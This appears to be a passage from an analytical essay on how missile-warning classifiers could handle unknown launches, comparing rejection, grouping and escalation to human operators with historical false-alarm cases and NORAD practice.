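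Experts at the time also disagreed. A panel sponsored by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive (2016). A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the White House panel's report a "whitewash" and cited underwater sound recordings that pointed to a nuclear test at sea. For a single event, evidence from a different kind of sensor is probably more useful than a collection of other unexplained events.

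### Conditions that favour each design

Grouping is useful only if it finishes in time. Let r be the number of tests per day, d the detection rate, k the number of examples needed, L the number of days analysts take to check and label a group, and T the number of days until an attack. The operators will have a labelled class before the attack if

k / (r × d) + L < T

With two tests a day and five days for checking, the new class is ready after about 16 days. Grouping would help against an attack that comes after a month, but not one that comes after a week. If the state never flies the weapon before using it, r is zero and no group can form, so the operators have to rely on rejection.

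The combined design works best when a weapon appears repeatedly in tests or exercises before anyone uses it in an attack. Missile warning has long benefited from such tests. Hart and Goldwater explain that US satellites compared each launch's heat signature with those they had previously recorded from Soviet missiles. A more recent mission directive for Space Delta 4, a US Space Force unit that operates missile-warning sensors, lists collecting signature intelligence as one of the sensors' tasks.

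Discovery without rejection makes most sense for searching old recordings, when nobody needs an immediate answer. It can also help if a new weapon resembles a known one so closely that the classifier rarely flags it. If the classifier flags only 10% of the new weapon's tests, the combined design would need 200 tests to collect 20 examples, while the discover-only design would have all 200. But if both designs use the same embedding, grouping may also fail to separate the new weapon from the known one.

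The cost of errors also matters. Raising an alert for every flag is better than raising none if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alert > false flags per real flag

At two tests a day, the right-hand side is 26 for the loose threshold and about 1 for the strict one. If the state tests the weapon only once a month, the figures rise to about 1,600 and 60, so each false alert has to do much less harm for the warnings to be worthwhile.

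Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes how US Strategic Command made this trade-off differently for two kinds of warning. Hayes relies on a partly redacted instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. Short-range missiles leave troops little time to take cover, so the command put speed first when warning forces in the field and accepted more false reports. It required warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States to be "unambiguous", because an error could be catastrophic. But it conceded in the same instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes considers it misleading to design a system on the assumption that its information will be unambiguous.

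A group of similar launches can be useful even if it is labeled late or never. The system can show the person on duty that a new launch resembles 30 earlier ones, and where those came down. A reject-only system would flag the same launch as unknown without linking it to the earlier ones.

### What an "unknown" should trigger

When air defence forces label an aircraft "unidentified", they then try to identify it. In a NATO video published by Dover Air Force Base, air traffic controllers first try to contact the aircraft. If this fails, commanders may send fighters, whose pilots have 15 minutes to take off and then fly close enough to see what it is. A fact sheet from the US Western Air Defense Sector lists similar steps for NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. These range from monitoring a track to intercepting and escorting the aircraft. In a typical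 intercept, according to The Watch, military aircraft fly alongside a civilian one, identify it and lead it out of restricted airspace.

Operators cannot contact a missile by radio or inspect it from an aircraft, so missile warning relies on a second sensor. Hart and Goldwater describe a system in which satellites detected the heat of a launch and ground radars then tracked the object. The two types of sensor rely on different physical effects, so the same disturbance is unlikely to cause false readings in both.

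The response to ambiguous data had three levels. A missile display conference brought together the officers on duty at four command posts. If the NORAD commander thought that a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect US forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president. These are the numbers for 1979 and the first half of 1980:

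| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

A launch-warning classifier could use similar levels. It would store every unknown detection, and software would check the detection's path and look for a matching radar track. The person on duty would see the detections that passed the strict threshold, headed towards defended territory or appeared on a second sensor. Detections that met several of these conditions would go to more senior people.

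Some protective steps can reasonably begin before anyone knows what the object is, if they are easy to reverse. In a 1980 memo published by the National Security Archive, US defense secretary Harold Brown wrote that bombers had to go on higher alert at any warning of missiles, however unlikely. But he also told President Carter, as quoted by Time, that there was "no chance" of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information.

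Even reversible steps have drawbacks. On 3 June 1980, the faulty chip led bomber crews to start their engines and an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, had told its duty officer to alert them on any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater report that after the incident, it required the officer, under most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors.

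The main reason to send unknowns to people is that they can use information the classifier doesn't have. During the false alert of 3 June 1980, staff phoned other command posts and compared displays. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly recognized the computer's errors. A classifier with a fixed list of classes can't investigate what an unfamiliar object is, so rejecting the object is of little use unless a person investigates it.

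People may learn to ignore the flags, which is the main reason for caution. At the loose threshold, only about one flag in 27 is real. That threshold flags 95% of weapon tests, compared with about 50% at the strict one. If the person on duty properly checks fewer than about 53% of the loose threshold's flags, the system will catch fewer tests than it would with the strict threshold and full attention. Someone checking 52 flags a day alongside other duties could easily fall below that level.

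Evidence from real warning centres is thin. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the US State Department, said after the training-tape incident that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of "complacency" in handling them. One official's impression doesn't show that anybody missed a real threat. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about the confusion after staff had recognized the data as false. They asked whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began while they were searching for the fault.

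The combined design alerts the person on duty only about twice a day, which reduces the risk of complacency. If analysts identify a stored group as hazy missiles, the system can stop sending those detections to the person on duty. It should keep checking them, because a real weapon might resemble that group.

### Similar events are not necessarily hostile

A grouping algorithm compares measurements such as brightness and burn time, not the intentions of whoever launched the object. So it could group a new space rocket with a missile on a test flight and the same missile in an attack.

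Natural objects can also cause a cluster of alarming detections. In October 1960, an early warning radar in Greenland indicated dozens of incoming Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest alert level. The detections had a common source, the moon rising over Norway, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

Unidentified objects generally turn out to be harmless. Kirkpatrick, who led the US Defense Department's office for investigating them, said in remarks published by Joint Base San Antonio that most objects reported to the office looked like balloons, drones, clutter or natural phenomena. The mix would be different for launch detections, but the satellite's operators should also expect most unknowns to have ordinary causes.

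Operators who know an object's type must still work out whether it is a threat. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched several submarine missiles of a known type from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. This would normally have caused little concern, but the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, so officers called a threat assessment conference. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive records that the conference ended after five minutes, once they established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Union.

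The 2011 instruction likewise separates detecting an event from deciding whether it threatens anyone, a decision that depends on details such as direction and location. A warning system should therefore report a detection's class and its path separately, because an object of unknown type heading for a city is much more urgent than a known missile heading for its usual test range.

Operators may also relax too soon when a new launch matches a group with a harmless record, such as 30 recorded launches that all landed on a test range. An opponent could exploit this by repeating harmless tests before an attack. The system should check the path of every launch, whatever the group's record.

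### Objects that never reach the classifier

All three designs depend on the new object reaching the classifier, but many sensors discard most of what they pick up before that stage. In remarks reported by Government Executive (2023), VanHerck, then the commander of NORAD, said that radars use "velocity gates" to remove slow-moving clutter. These filters suit a system that looks for fast aircraft and missiles, but they can also remove balloons.

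NORAD adjusted its filters after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America in early 2023. Lt.-Gen. Pelletier told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the change let radars detect slower objects that reflect less of the signal. This is probably why NORAD detected several more objects over the following weeks, but the change also raised the risk of false contacts from birds and dust. A rejection threshold involves the same trade-off, except that NORAD's filter had been removing unknown objects before anyone could flag, store or group them.

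The problem is likely to grow as opponents use more varied weapons. Morrison, Charron and Fergusson (2026) list one-way attack drones and surveillance balloons among the threats NORAD must now handle. Hayes doubts that a warning system focused on ballistic missiles can reliably track cruise missiles, drones and autonomous vehicles.

### Where public information ends

The documents that would show how military systems classify an unfamiliar launch are heavily redacted. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) describes who reports a launch and in what words. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a warning. Infrared events such as explosions and fires have a separate message type. But the released version redacts the criteria for counting a detection as a valid missile event, so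 outsiders can't tell whether a launch that matches no known type would meet them.

The number of false alarms is also secret. Nobody has published recent counts of the events the system detects and dismisses each day, so the figures from 1979 and 1980 remain among the best available. Hayes notes that operators may see between 6 and 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and that hundreds may fly in a day of war. Strategic Command's measures of its own performance are redacted too. Hayes assumes that AI now supplements the system, but the public versions of the two instructions don't show whether any part of the system rejects unknown types or groups them.

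The public definitions may leave a gap. U.S. Strategic Command defines a missed event as a missile event that meets the release criteria but no operator reports. A new weapon that fell outside those criteria would not count as missed, even if nobody reported it.
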